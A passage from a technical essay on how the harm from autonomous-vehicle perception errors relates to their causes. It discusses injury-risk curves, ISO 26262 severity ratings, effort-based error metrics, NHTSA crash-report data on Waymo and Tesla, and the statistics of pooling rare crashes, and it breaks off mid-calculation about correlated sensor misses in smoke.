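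On either curve, an adult hit at 14 mph would avoid serious injury more than 90 per cent of the time, so the girl's minor injuries are almost no evidence about whether the car hit her at 6 mph or 14. Both curves also leave out children, so they do not strictly apply to her. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* reports tests in which a small robot and a heavier, scooter-like device hit a 15 kg child dummy in the chest at about 7 mph. The estimated risk of severe injury was 32 per cent for the robot and 51 per cent for the scooter-like device. A nine-year-old is much bigger than that dummy, and a car's front is a different shape, so these numbers cannot replace the 3 per cent in the table. But they are a good reason not to assume that a 6 mph impact is nearly harmless for a child.

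The curves would also mislead in the San Francisco case. They give a 16 or 11 per cent risk of serious injury at 18.6 mph, the speed of the robotaxi's first impact, but they describe pedestrians hit by one vehicle, and the woman had just landed on the road after the Nissan hit her.

Severity also varies widely within one kind of event. Campolettano and colleagues found 42 pedestrian collisions in about 66 million miles of dash-camera data from Los Angeles. Impact speeds ranged from 1 to 40 mph, and the estimated risk of serious injury ranged from under 2 to about 55 per cent. Nascimento and colleagues count all such collisions equally in their odds ratios for injected errors.

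For the same reason, engineers need more than the average detection distance. With one cause of late detection, a car travelling at 30 mph, with the same delay and braking as before, might detect every pedestrian at 14 metres. With another, it might detect four out of five at 17 metres, just far enough away to stop, and the fifth at 2 metres. The average is 14 metres in both cases, and the risk of serious injury is similar, at 9 and 10 per cent. But the risk of death is about 0.3 per cent for the first cause and 1.4 per cent for the second, because nearly all the deaths come from the pedestrians the car detects at 2 metres and hits at full speed.

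### When the cause comes back in

The impact-speed formula has no term for the underlying cause, which matters only when it changes one of the other terms:

| Case | Car's speed | Detected at | Delay | Braking | Impact speed | Adult's risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry street | 17 mph | 6 m | 0.3 s | 7 m/s² | 5 mph | 3% |
| Overloaded computer | 17 mph | 6 m | 0.6 s | 7 m/s² | 14 mph | 9% |
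| Ice | 17 mph | 6 m | 0.3 s | 1 m/s² | 16 mph | 12% |
| Motorway | 65 mph | 60 m | 0.3 s | 7 m/s² | 25 mph | 34% |

In the first three cases, the error is the same when measured by distance, but the overloaded computer increases t and the ice weakens the braking. In the motorway case, the difference is speed. On a 30 mph street, a detection at 60 metres would leave more than 40 metres to spare. Suppose a detector performs poorly on people in reflective work clothes. Most of these errors will happen near roadworks, many of them on fast roads, so they will cause more severe injuries than errors that happen mainly in car parks.

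The cause of a perception failure can also reduce its severity. If the software recognises fog and slows the car, v0 falls, so a late detection in fog may do less harm than one in clear weather.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers rarely calculate a separate injury probability for every possible failure. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, they sort *hazardous events* into classes. A hazardous event is a failure in a particular driving situation, and Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights going out on a winding country road at night. Engineers rate each event in three ways:

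- **Severity**, from S0 to S3, as in the MoSAFE example.
- **Exposure**, from E0 to E4, for how often the car is in a situation like that.
- **Controllability**, from C0 to C3, for how well the people involved can avoid the harm. EE World Online describes this as the relative likelihood that a typical driver can prevent the injury.

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test the part. The standard uses a lookup table, although EE World Online writes this as a multiplication. Adding the class numbers gives the same result as the table, with a total of 10 for D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A. A lower total, or a zero in any class, requires only ordinary quality management.

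A robotaxi that fails to brake for a pedestrian on a fast city street would typically be rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability. These add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. With driver assistance and a driver who could easily step in, controllability might be C1, and the same error would be rated ASIL B. The rating doesn't depend on which software flaw or broken sensor stopped the car from braking, or on how often that happens. ISO 26262 therefore assumes something close to the transfer condition, since every fault with the same hazardous effect in the same situation gets the same rating.

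Injury-risk curves can make the severity rating less of a guess. The standard's guidance puts an event in S2 when the chance of an injury of level 3 or worse exceeds 10 per cent, and in S3 when the chance of one of level 5 or worse does. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the S2 threshold is at about 15 mph. They have no curve for level 5, but the risk of death reaches 10 per cent at 31 mph, which is a rough substitute. Combined with the impact-speed formula, these thresholds give approximate classes for a car approaching an adult pedestrian at 40 mph:

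| Detection distance | Impact speed | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Over 28 m | No collision | S0 |
| 25 to 28 m | Up to 15 mph | S0 or S1 |
| 14 to 25 m | 15 to 31 mph | S2 |
| Under 14 m | Over 31 mph | S3 |

### Rating a neural network's weaknesses

Engineers disagree about whether this method suits neural networks. Pavlitska and colleagues applied it to five weaknesses of the networks used for perception: poor generalisation, high computing needs, decisions that people cannot explain, implausible outputs, and sensitivity to small or malicious changes in the input. They combined it with a parallel method for security threats, in which engineers rate how feasible an attack is instead of how often a situation arises.

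They argue that this is practical because carmakers already have to use both methods, and a rough ranking helps them decide which weaknesses to work on first. In the security ratings, Pavlitska and colleagues judged the impact to be high both for a network that fails on an object it has never seen and for one that sees an empty road because someone has put a misleading sticker on a vehicle. One would expect this if the consequences depend on the error and the situation rather than the cause.

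The objections to treating the results as measurements are stronger. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgment, not checked against incident data or by a panel of experts. ISO 26262 does not mention neural networks, and poor generalisation is not a hazardous event as the standard defines it. A network that generalises poorly might miss a hatchback in a car park or a person on a motorway, and those failures belong in different severity classes. Being unable to explain a decision does not injure anyone directly, but it can stop engineers from finding a flaw that does.

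The ratings also depend on whether a driver is assumed to be able to take over. Pavlitska and colleagues, who studied automation at Levels 3 and 4, rated the controllability of implausible outputs, such as false obstacles, as C2 because a driver could possibly regain control. They rated malicious inputs C3 because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. Both would be C3 in a robotaxi, where no driver could take over.

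The ratings are more useful if engineers rate a hazardous event, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian at 40 mph, and treat the network's weaknesses only as possible causes. A safety case that starts from the error does the same.

### Measuring the effort to avoid a crash

A detector under test can make tens of thousands of errors, far too many for engineers to rate by hand. Kaul and colleagues (March 2026) propose scoring each one automatically by the effort a car would need to respond to it. Their *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* defines three scores:

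- **Maximum Deceleration Rate**, for missed objects, is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment during the miss.
- **False Speed Reduction**, for false detections, is the speed the car would lose by braking for something that isn't there. It is the average braking multiplied by how long the false detection lasts.
- **Lateral Evasion Acceleration**, for both, is the least sideways acceleration that would steer the car clear.

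The braking score is the impact-speed formula turned round. Setting the impact speed to zero and solving for the deceleration gives

a = v0² / (2(d − v0·t))

where v0 is now the speed at which the car is closing on the object. Kaul and colleagues also allow for a missed vehicle that is itself braking or accelerating. They assume a delay of 0.3 seconds and treat 10 metres per second squared as the limit of what a car can do. A score above 4 counts as critical, and one above 6 as an imminent danger. For the 6-metre detection at 17 mph, the required braking is 7.8, so it would fall in the highest category.

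For false detections, duration affects the score more than intensity does. In one recorded scene, a false detection that called for mild braking of 1.46 metres per second squared lasted 12 seconds and scored 17.5 metres per second. Another called for 6.4 metres per second squared but lasted only 1.5 seconds, and scored 9.5. A passenger or the driver behind might well find the second one more alarming. The highest score was 200 metres per second (720 km/h), which is more speed than any car could lose. The scores come from recorded drives in which the car never reacts, so the calculation keeps adding up braking long after a real car would have stopped.

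A missed object can look much less dangerous when the assessment considers steering as well as braking. In the same scene, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for 19 seconds. The braking score reached its limit of 10, but a gentle lane change, with a sideways acceleration of about 0.5 metres per second squared, would have avoided the vehicle. The steering calculation does not account for whether the next lane was free.

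Kaul and colleagues tested three detectors on two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Weighting errors by effort changed which detector looked better. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer false cars than CenterPoint, but they lasted longer and would have made the self-driving car lose about 50 per cent more speed in total. BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, reduced the lost speed to less than an eighth of CenterPoint's but had the highest number of critical misses of cars, 919 against 764 for CenterPoint and 696 for AB3DMOT.

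### What the effort scores leave out

The braking score measures effort rather than severity, and its 10-point limit hides the difference. Suppose two cars would each need to brake at 12 metres per second squared to avoid a person, one from 17 mph and one from 65 mph. Both get a score of 10. If each can brake at only 7 metres per second squared, the slower car hits the person at 11 mph and the faster one at 42 mph. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, the risk of serious injury is 6 per cent at 11 mph and 86 per cent at 42 mph. The braking score is good for finding misses that a car could not have recovered from, but ranking them by harm requires the impact-speed formula.

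The scores also don't depend on who is hit. Kaul and colleagues evaluated only cars and trucks, and a missed truck counts the same as a missed person at the same distance and speed. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) score harm more directly in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*. For each dangerous object that the software misses, they estimate the severity of a collision from the impact speed and the type of road user. They then multiply the detector's score by 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it risks minor injuries, 0.5 if it risks serious ones, and 0 if someone would probably die, so one likely death reduces the score for that frame to zero. These weights are value judgments that physics doesn't determine.

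Volk and colleagues also adjust for the weather, unlike Kaul and colleagues, who use a fixed limit of 10. They look ahead for 1.1 times as long as the car needs to stop. At 50 km/h, that is about 2.2 seconds on a dry road if the car brakes at 7 m/s², and about 15 seconds on ice if it brakes at 1 m/s². Missing a distant car may therefore count as dangerous on ice even if it would be safe on a dry road.

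### Why 65 to 93 per cent is not proof of safety

Between 65 and 93 per cent of errors across the detectors and datasets fell below Kaul and colleagues' thresholds. They say the scores are suitable for screening errors and finding failures worth studying, "not safety certification", and they do not present the percentages as evidence that the detectors are safe.

Extra harmless errors lower the percentage of a detector's errors that are critical, even if the number of critical errors stays the same. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint reported 108,054 false cars, of which 372 were critical, while AB3DMOT reported 56,614, of which 312 were critical. CenterPoint made more critical errors, although they were a smaller share of its false cars (0.3 per cent against 0.6).

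The thresholds apply only after a crude check on whether a collision is possible. The check covers every position each vehicle could reach within five seconds, ignoring lanes and road edges, so it includes oncoming cars on the other side of the road. About 90 per cent of the "critical" missed cars on nuScenes were outside the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to one side. The nuScenes validation set covers about 50 minutes of driving, so AB3DMOT's 696 critical misses would mean a near-emergency every four seconds.

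Kaul and colleagues also tried a stricter check that projects a single path for each vehicle. The three detectors missed about 12,700 cars and trucks in total, and the stricter check reduced the number counted as critical from 2,946 (23 per cent) to 47 (0.4 per cent). Neither percentage is reliable, because the stricter check can overlook a collision that happens when a vehicle turns or changes lane.

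The matching rule also counts a car as missed if the detector reports it 2.1 metres from its true position, even though a planner might handle that error well. And because the cars in the recordings never respond to the errors, the score cannot show whether a crash would have followed. In a real drive, a small error can put the car in a position where the next error is serious. To test for this, engineers have to inject the errors in simulation and see whether the car hits anything, and how fast.

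## What incident data can show about outcomes and causes

Analysts can use records of real crashes to check predictions about speed and injury. In the United States, the main source of these records for self-driving cars is the reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. These reports describe the outcome of each crash in some detail but often contain nothing about what the perception software got wrong.

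### Who reports what

NHTSA names the companies that must report, from carmakers such as Ford to developers of self-driving shuttles. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, a crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before it began until it ended. The deadline depends on the outcome and on the type of system:

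| Outcome | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys in any vehicle | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report needed |
| Damage over $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report needed |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the next month | No report needed |

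The 30-second window includes crashes in which a driver grabs the wheel at the last moment, so a system reported as "engaged" may not have been driving at impact. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed a grass median in New Jersey and killed the driver of an oncoming car. Tesla reported its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* (2026), but that status does not show whether the driver had already taken over.

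Before the 2025 changes, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however slight the damage. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency often did not follow up a one-day report for several days, and that duplicate reports from different companies sometimes caused confusion. It now estimates the companies' paperwork at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The changes make it harder to compare crash reports from year to year. If another car rolled into a robotaxi at a red light and did $500 of damage, the robotaxi company would have had to report it in May 2025 but would not have to now. An analyst could mistake a drop in reports caused by the new threshold for an improvement in safety.

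### What the form records

The outcome fields include the worst injury suffered or alleged, whether air bags deployed, what the car hit, which parts of the car made contact and how fast it was going. These fields do not quite match the quantities in a severity assessment. NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), counts an injury as "serious" if it required hospitalisation or emergency treatment. A cut that needs stitches in an emergency department could therefore be serious in the data but not on an injury-risk curve. The guide also defines pre-crash speed as the car's speed "at the time of the incident", which could mean before braking or at impact. In Santa Monica, by Waymo's account, the car was going 17 mph before braking and under 6 mph at impact.

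No field records what the perception software reported, when it first detected the object, or why it made an error. A weather field can record fog, but not whether the fog hid anything from the sensors, and there is no field for glare. The NHTSA guide, which predates the 2025 form, lists fields for lighting and the speed limit, but California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025), which uses the newer federal field names, has neither. NHTSA publishes the month of a crash but not the day, and may withhold the address, so outsiders often cannot work out whether a car was heading into a low sun.

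Any explanation must therefore come from the narrative, the company's own description of the crash. A company can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. Tesla withheld all three for the New Jersey crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from records with so much removed.

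Researchers who use the data to predict injuries have the same problem. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, analysed 1,477 crashes of automated driving systems. In their model, moderate or worse injuries depended mostly on the speed limit and the operating context, while less severe outcomes depended mainly on what the car collided with and how the vehicles were moving. This fits the idea that the situation determines the harm, but it doesn't show that the cause of a perception failure makes no difference, because the model had no information about causes. Severe injuries were so rare that the researchers added synthetic records to the training data, but these cannot supply causes that are missing from the real records.

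### Seventy-eight serious Waymo crashes

Waymo's narratives are more informative than Tesla's. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) uses those from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 to examine the 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an air bag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
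| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Another vehicle or a bicycle collided with a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. The review concludes that other drivers caused most of the 78 crashes and that Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always ones of excessive caution. These conclusions are plausible but depend largely on Waymo's descriptions of the crashes. One of Waymo's mistakes may not have involved a perception failure. A routing error took a car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and the car stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road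 below.

Two of the rear-end crashes may have followed a false detection. In one, Waymo wrote that its car had stopped after the "detection of a potential nearby emergency vehicle", but there may have been no such vehicle. In the other, the car started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo did not explain why. An analyst could not tell either crash from an ordinary rear-end crash using only the form's other fields.

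The reason a robotaxi stopped may not matter for estimating injuries. If a driver hits a stopped robotaxi from behind at 20 mph, the force is the same whether the robotaxi stopped for a red light or for an imaginary ambulance. Analysts can therefore use ordinary rear-end crashes at similar speeds to estimate how serious the injuries would be after a false detection. They cannot estimate how often false detections lead to a collision, because companies do not have to report false detections when the driver behind stops in time.

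One of the unclear cases shows the risk of applying a lesson too broadly. In November 2025 a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona. The car ran over the teenager's foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more cautious about moving after a crash because a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Staying still protects someone lying under the car but prolongs the harm to someone trapped beneath a wheel. The software needs to know where the person is to choose correctly, and Cruise's software got the person's location wrong.

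### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo (2026) reports 841 fewer injury crashes than that benchmark up to the end of June 2026, a reduction of 82 per cent. The benchmark must therefore be about 841 / 0.82 = 1,026 crashes, which leaves about 185 for Waymo. The same arithmetic works for the other outcomes that Waymo and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) report:

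| Outcome over 271 million miles | Reduction | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | About 1,026 | About 185 |
| Air bag deployed | 82% | About 435 | About 78 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | About 92 | 6 or 7 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | About 58 | About 3 |

Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and the distances people drive, counting only city streets. It applies a 32 per cent correction to injury crashes because drivers do not always report minor ones. The correction makes Waymo's advantage look larger, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters. The reduction in serious-injury crashes also remains large after allowing for the small number of crashes. If Waymo had three, its long-run average over that distance could be as high as nine, which is still about 85 per cent below the benchmark.

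In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash narratives and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, driverless Waymos had a crash rate 68 per cent lower than human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. The analysis was independent, but it used mileage and crash descriptions supplied by Waymo. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading narratives by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

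Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that average human drivers include distracted people in old cars, so comparing them with Waymo may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but a weaker one to the claim that its cars cause less harm than the traffic they replace. Koopman objects that such totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

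Koopman's objection matters more for comparing causes. If a new defect caused one serious-injury crash per 100 million miles, it would add about three over 271 million miles, doubling Waymo's total. Half of the serious crashes would then have a single cause, but the reduction against human drivers would fall only from 95 to about 90 per cent.

### Crashes missing from the records

Companies can report only the crashes they know about. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, and that the counts are not statistically representative. Companies also don't have to report how far their cars drive, so crash rates can be calculated only for those that volunteer their mileage, as Waymo does.

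Tesla's cars transmit a lot of data, but the company told NHTSA that it could not uniformly identify all crashes involving FSD. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator's view that these "internal data and labeling limitations" could have led to under-reporting in its investigation of poor-visibility crashes. If the missing crashes were a random sample, the rest would still represent severity fairly. But a company that finds crashes mainly through air-bag signals could miss collisions with pedestrians, which may not set off the air bags.

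Reporting thresholds can distort comparisons of crash severity even when every company follows the rules. In a hypothetical example, two fleets each have 100 crashes: 10 with serious injuries, 20 that set off air bags without hurting anyone, and 70 with only $2,000 of damage. If the first fleet uses an automated driving system, its company reports all 100, and 10 per cent are serious. If the second uses driver assistance, its company reports only the 30 that caused serious injuries or set off air bags, and 33 per cent are serious. Comparing the two percentages would wrongly suggest that crashes with driver assistance were more than three times as likely to cause serious injury.

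The reports don't include errors that end without a crash. Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 without a collision, so the order did not require the company to report those entries. Analysts can use the reports to estimate how often a crash causes serious injury. To estimate how often a perception error causes a crash, they would also need to know the number of harmless errors, which only the companies can count.

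### Why analysts pool causes

Analysts often combine failures with different causes because serious crashes are so rare. If serious crashes happen at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 3.0 / n

This is the *rule of three*. With no events in 271 million miles, the true rate could still be one in 90 million.

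Dividing the evidence by cause weakens the limits it can place on serious crash rates. Suppose analysts suspect ten causes and none has led to a serious crash in *n* miles. The upper limit for each cause is 3/*n*, and these add up to 30/*n*, but treating the ten causes as one group gives a limit of 3/*n* from the same driving. The limit is weaker still for a cause that arises only in certain conditions. If 2 per cent of the 271 million miles were in strong glare, a record of no serious crashes in glare would show only that the rate is below one per 1.8 million miles of glare.

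Driving more miles is a slow way to learn how often one cause leads to serious crashes. To show that a cause produces at most one serious crash per billion miles, a company would need to drive three billion miles without a serious crash from that cause. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, three billion miles would take 15 years, and the software would change many times in that time.

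Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose estimating crash rates faster by simulating traffic in which dangerous events are more common, then correcting for the difference. If cars cut in 1,000 times as often as in reality, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of one. The method can estimate an overall crash rate without engineers having to know how the car's software works, but it does not separate crashes by cause.

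The rule of three also applies to the chance of harm after an error. None of Waymo's 12 school-bus citations involved a collision, which by the rule is compatible with a collision rate of up to 3/12, or 25 per cent, for such passings. The rule is rough for small numbers, and an exact calculation gives 22 per cent.

### What pooling can hide

In a hypothetical example, a fleet has had 50 crashes from two causes, A and B. Engineers then release a repair that prevents 90 per cent of the crashes from cause A and none from cause B.

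| | Crashes before | Serious before | Share serious | Crashes after | Serious crashes expected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A | 40 | 4 | 10% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Cause B | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 | 5.0 |
| Both | 50 | 9 | 18% | 14 | 5.4 |

An analyst who had pooled the causes would expect 18 per cent of the remaining 14 crashes to be serious:

0.18 × 14 = 2.5

The correct expectation is more than twice that:

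(0.10 × 4) + (0.50 × 10) = 5.4

The pooled figure of 18 per cent was right for the original mix of crashes, but the repair changed the mix. Total crashes fell by 72 per cent, but serious ones fell by only 40 per cent. An analyst using the pooled figure would have expected both to fall by 72 per cent.

Estimating each cause separately is also imprecise. With 5 serious crashes out of 10, the true share for cause B could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. But even 19 per cent is above the pooled 18 per cent, so the analyst has good reason not to pool the causes.

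The difference would be much harder to detect with fewer crashes. Suppose the fleet had eight crashes from cause A and two from cause B, with one serious crash from each. Even if the causes were equally dangerous, at least one of the two serious crashes would come from cause B by chance about 38 per cent of the time. An analyst would have no statistical reason to separate the causes, although the repair could still have the same misleading effect.

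The Standing General Order reports cannot be used for even this simple check because they have no field for sorting the crashes into A and B. NHTSA could add one field for the form of the perception error and another for its cause, if known. Operators of automated driving systems usually have the recordings needed to fill in the first. The second would often be blank at the five-day deadline, and companies would probably ask to keep it confidential. The 2025 changes instead reduced the number of fields.

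### Human crashes as evidence about machines

Engineers sometimes use statistics on human drivers' crashes to argue that a safety case has not overlooked any hazards. Salay and colleagues, in their Integration Safety Case for Perception, cite a typology of the situations that lead to crashes, which covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. Engineers who analysed the consequences of perception errors in all of these situations would miss only those that lead to the other 0.6 per cent.

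This is reasonable evidence about traffic situations. A stopped car ahead or an oncoming vehicle during a left turn is dangerous whether a person or a machine fails to notice it. The evidence is also stronger because most crashes of automated vehicles seem to happen in ordinary conditions. Liu and colleagues cite research in which more than 90 per cent of crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

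The 99.4 per cent is much weaker evidence about how often a machine will crash in each situation. It measures where people fail, and people have few crashes in situations they handle easily, however difficult those situations are for software. For example, if a lorry passes between a driver and a police officer who has told the driver to stop, few drivers forget the instruction. The figure also covers only crashes reported to the police, and Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes in the federal data were definitely or possibly serious enough for a police report.

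Suppose engineers allow for overlooked situations by adding 0.6 per cent of the human crash rate. If an error that only machines make caused crashes at 2 per cent of the human rate, the allowance would be less than a third of what was needed. The car might still be far safer than a human driver, but the safety case would be wrong about which hazards it covered.

Human crash records cannot contain several kinds of machine error:

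- **Objects created by the software.** Nascimento and colleagues show a camera system that turned an insect on the lens into a giant fly blocking the view around the car.
- **Errors in the whole scene at once.** Angular drift and latency, as in the simulated junction crossings, affect every vehicle's reported position together.
- **Loss of an object's history.** Uber's software had this fault in Tempe.
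- **Limits on where the system can drive.** In March 2026 a Waymo passenger in Miami wrote that the car had braked abruptly at the edge of its service area and blocked a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes.

Records of human driving also cannot show what happens when thousands of drivers acquire the same fault on the same day, because one person's lapse of attention does not affect anyone else's. A software release can give every car in a fleet the same weakness, as Waymo's did with school buses in August 2025, and cars that then met the same situation could all make the same mistake.

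## When a known consequence carries over to a new cause

An engineer who has studied one perception failure knows something about its outcome, frequency and remedy. Any of these may hold for a failure with a different cause even if the others do not. Each row of the table compares a known failure with a new one, and the last three columns show what carried over.

| Known failure, then new one | Causes | Form of error | Behaviour | Harm | Outcome? | Frequency? | Remedy? |
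|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, then San Francisco | Changing labels; another car's collision and a mostly hidden person | Late recognition; in San Francisco also a wrong position | Late braking; in San Francisco also pulling over | Death; severe injuries | First impact partly, dragging no | No | Partly: keep the person's tracking history |
| Williston, then Delray Beach | Trailer against a bright sky; camera and radar that never agreed | Missed truck | Held its speed | Both drivers died | Yes | Unknown | Attentive driver and road limits yes, new cameras no |
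| Tesla FSD in glare, then in fog or dust | Dazzled camera; scattered light | Vehicle ahead lost or missed in some crashes | Late warning or none | Nine crashes, one fatal | Only if the driver can see equally well | No | Partly |
| Waymo and school buses | Software fault; remote worker's wrong answer | Bus recognised but duty misjudged; false information about its signals | Drove past the bus | No collision | Behaviour yes, danger unknown | No | No |
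| Waymo and closed freeway lanes | Construction zone; police traffic break | Closure missed or underrated | Drove on | No collision | Behaviour similar, danger unknown | No | Probably not |
| Santa Monica, then a child in plain view (hypothetical) | SUV hid the child; detector flaw | None; late detection | Late braking | Minor injuries | Yes, at the same distance, speed and braking | No | Slower approach yes, better detector no |
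| Safety case for a stopped car (calculated) | Random noise; unfamiliar vehicle | 14 or more missed frames out of 55 | Stopped braking | Crash | Only for an unbroken run of misses | No: about 5,800 times higher | No |
| Simulated junction | None simulated | Missed crossing car | Drove into its path | Five times the odds of a collision | Assumed | Not measured | Not tested |

No row shows a frequency carrying over. The outcome carried over where the two failures matched in speed, what the car hit, how long the error lasted and what the car did afterwards. The remedies that carried over either reduced exposure or, like an attentive driver, still worked after the error had happened. Investigators write at length mainly about failures that caused harm or alarm, so these cases are not a representative sample. They are good evidence that a consequence can fail to carry over, but they don't show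 how often that happens.

### Other routes from cause to harm

The transfer condition fails when the cause affects the harm by some route other than the error itself, such as how long the error lasts. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's braking example, longer interruptions allowed harder collisions. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of motorway driving in which the chance of a severe accident in 9,100 hours is almost 2 per cent if the software overlooks one hazard in 10,000, and about 8 per cent if it overlooks five. Changing the average time for which it overlooks a hazard from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds made no visible difference, because the model gives every overlooked hazard the same chance of ending in an accident, however long it goes unnoticed.

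Weather can affect both a car's sensors and its grip on the road. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, calculated that a car travelling at 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second, needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*). They then tested how well five image detectors recognised a stop sign in simulated weather, and found that fog and low sun impaired recognition most. To pass, a detector had to recognise the sign confidently before the car was 25.55 metres away. They used that dry-road distance for every kind of weather, which is reasonable for comparing detectors but not for predicting collisions. A detector that recognised the sign at 30 metres in heavy rain would have passed, although by the same formula the car might have needed 51 metres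 to stop. Even on a wet road with twice that grip, it would have needed 32 metres.

The cause can also change what other people do, even when the car makes the same error and responds in the same way. Suppose a robotaxi stops in its lane for an object that does not exist, and a driver is following at 50 km/h. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so stopping takes about 35 metres. If a software flaw produced the false detection on a clear day, the driver can see the stopped robotaxi in time to stop. If the software mistook a bank of fog for an obstacle, the driver may not see the robotaxi until it is 25 metres away, and would then hit it at about 42 km/h.

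Some causes of perception failure arise mainly in places, or at speeds, where an error does more damage. Unfamiliar vehicles such as road rollers, for example, tend to be near people working on foot. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues accept that the hazards software overlooks may differ in kind and duration from those it detects easily. An average over all hazards could therefore be wrong for the overlooked ones.

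The consequences of a perception failure also depend on the manoeuvre. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein give the example of a car deciding whether to pull into the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle. The software only has to detect part of the obstacle to decide that it needs to pull out, even if it mistakes a tyre for a bin. But it must not miss a pedestrian, car or motorcycle in the other lane when it decides whether pulling out is safe. The same miss rate could therefore be harmless for one decision and dangerous for the other. A large obstacle may also hide the oncoming traffic, causing both the missed detection and the manoeuvre that makes it dangerous.

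Finally, a warning or fallback may respond to only some causes. Suppose a car can recognise a degraded camera image and slows down in time to avoid a crash in nine cases out of ten. If glare made it miss 100 vehicles that it would hit without slowing down, it would hit 10 of them. If a flaw in the tracking software made it miss the same 100 vehicles, it would hit them all, because the images would still be sharp. A misaligned sensor could also escape such a check, because it reports objects in the wrong place while still appearing to work normally, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

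Waymo's separate path check can reject a proposed path that would hit a car on the software's list of objects. If a car is missing from that list, the check can help only if it has another source of information about the road.

### Two sensors in smoke

One cause can also disable several sensors at once. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one stopped car in 1,000 in clear air and half of them in smoke, and there is smoke on 0.1 per cent of approaches. The car brakes if either sensor detects the vehicle ahead. The average miss rate of each sensor is

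(0.999 × 0.001) + (0.001 × 0.5) = 0.001499

An engineer who treated the sensors as independent would square this number and expect about 2.2 joint misses per million approaches. But smoke affects both sensors on the same approaches, so the engineer has to work out the joint rate in each condition before averaging:

(0.999 × 0.001²) + (0.001 × 0.5²) = 0.000251

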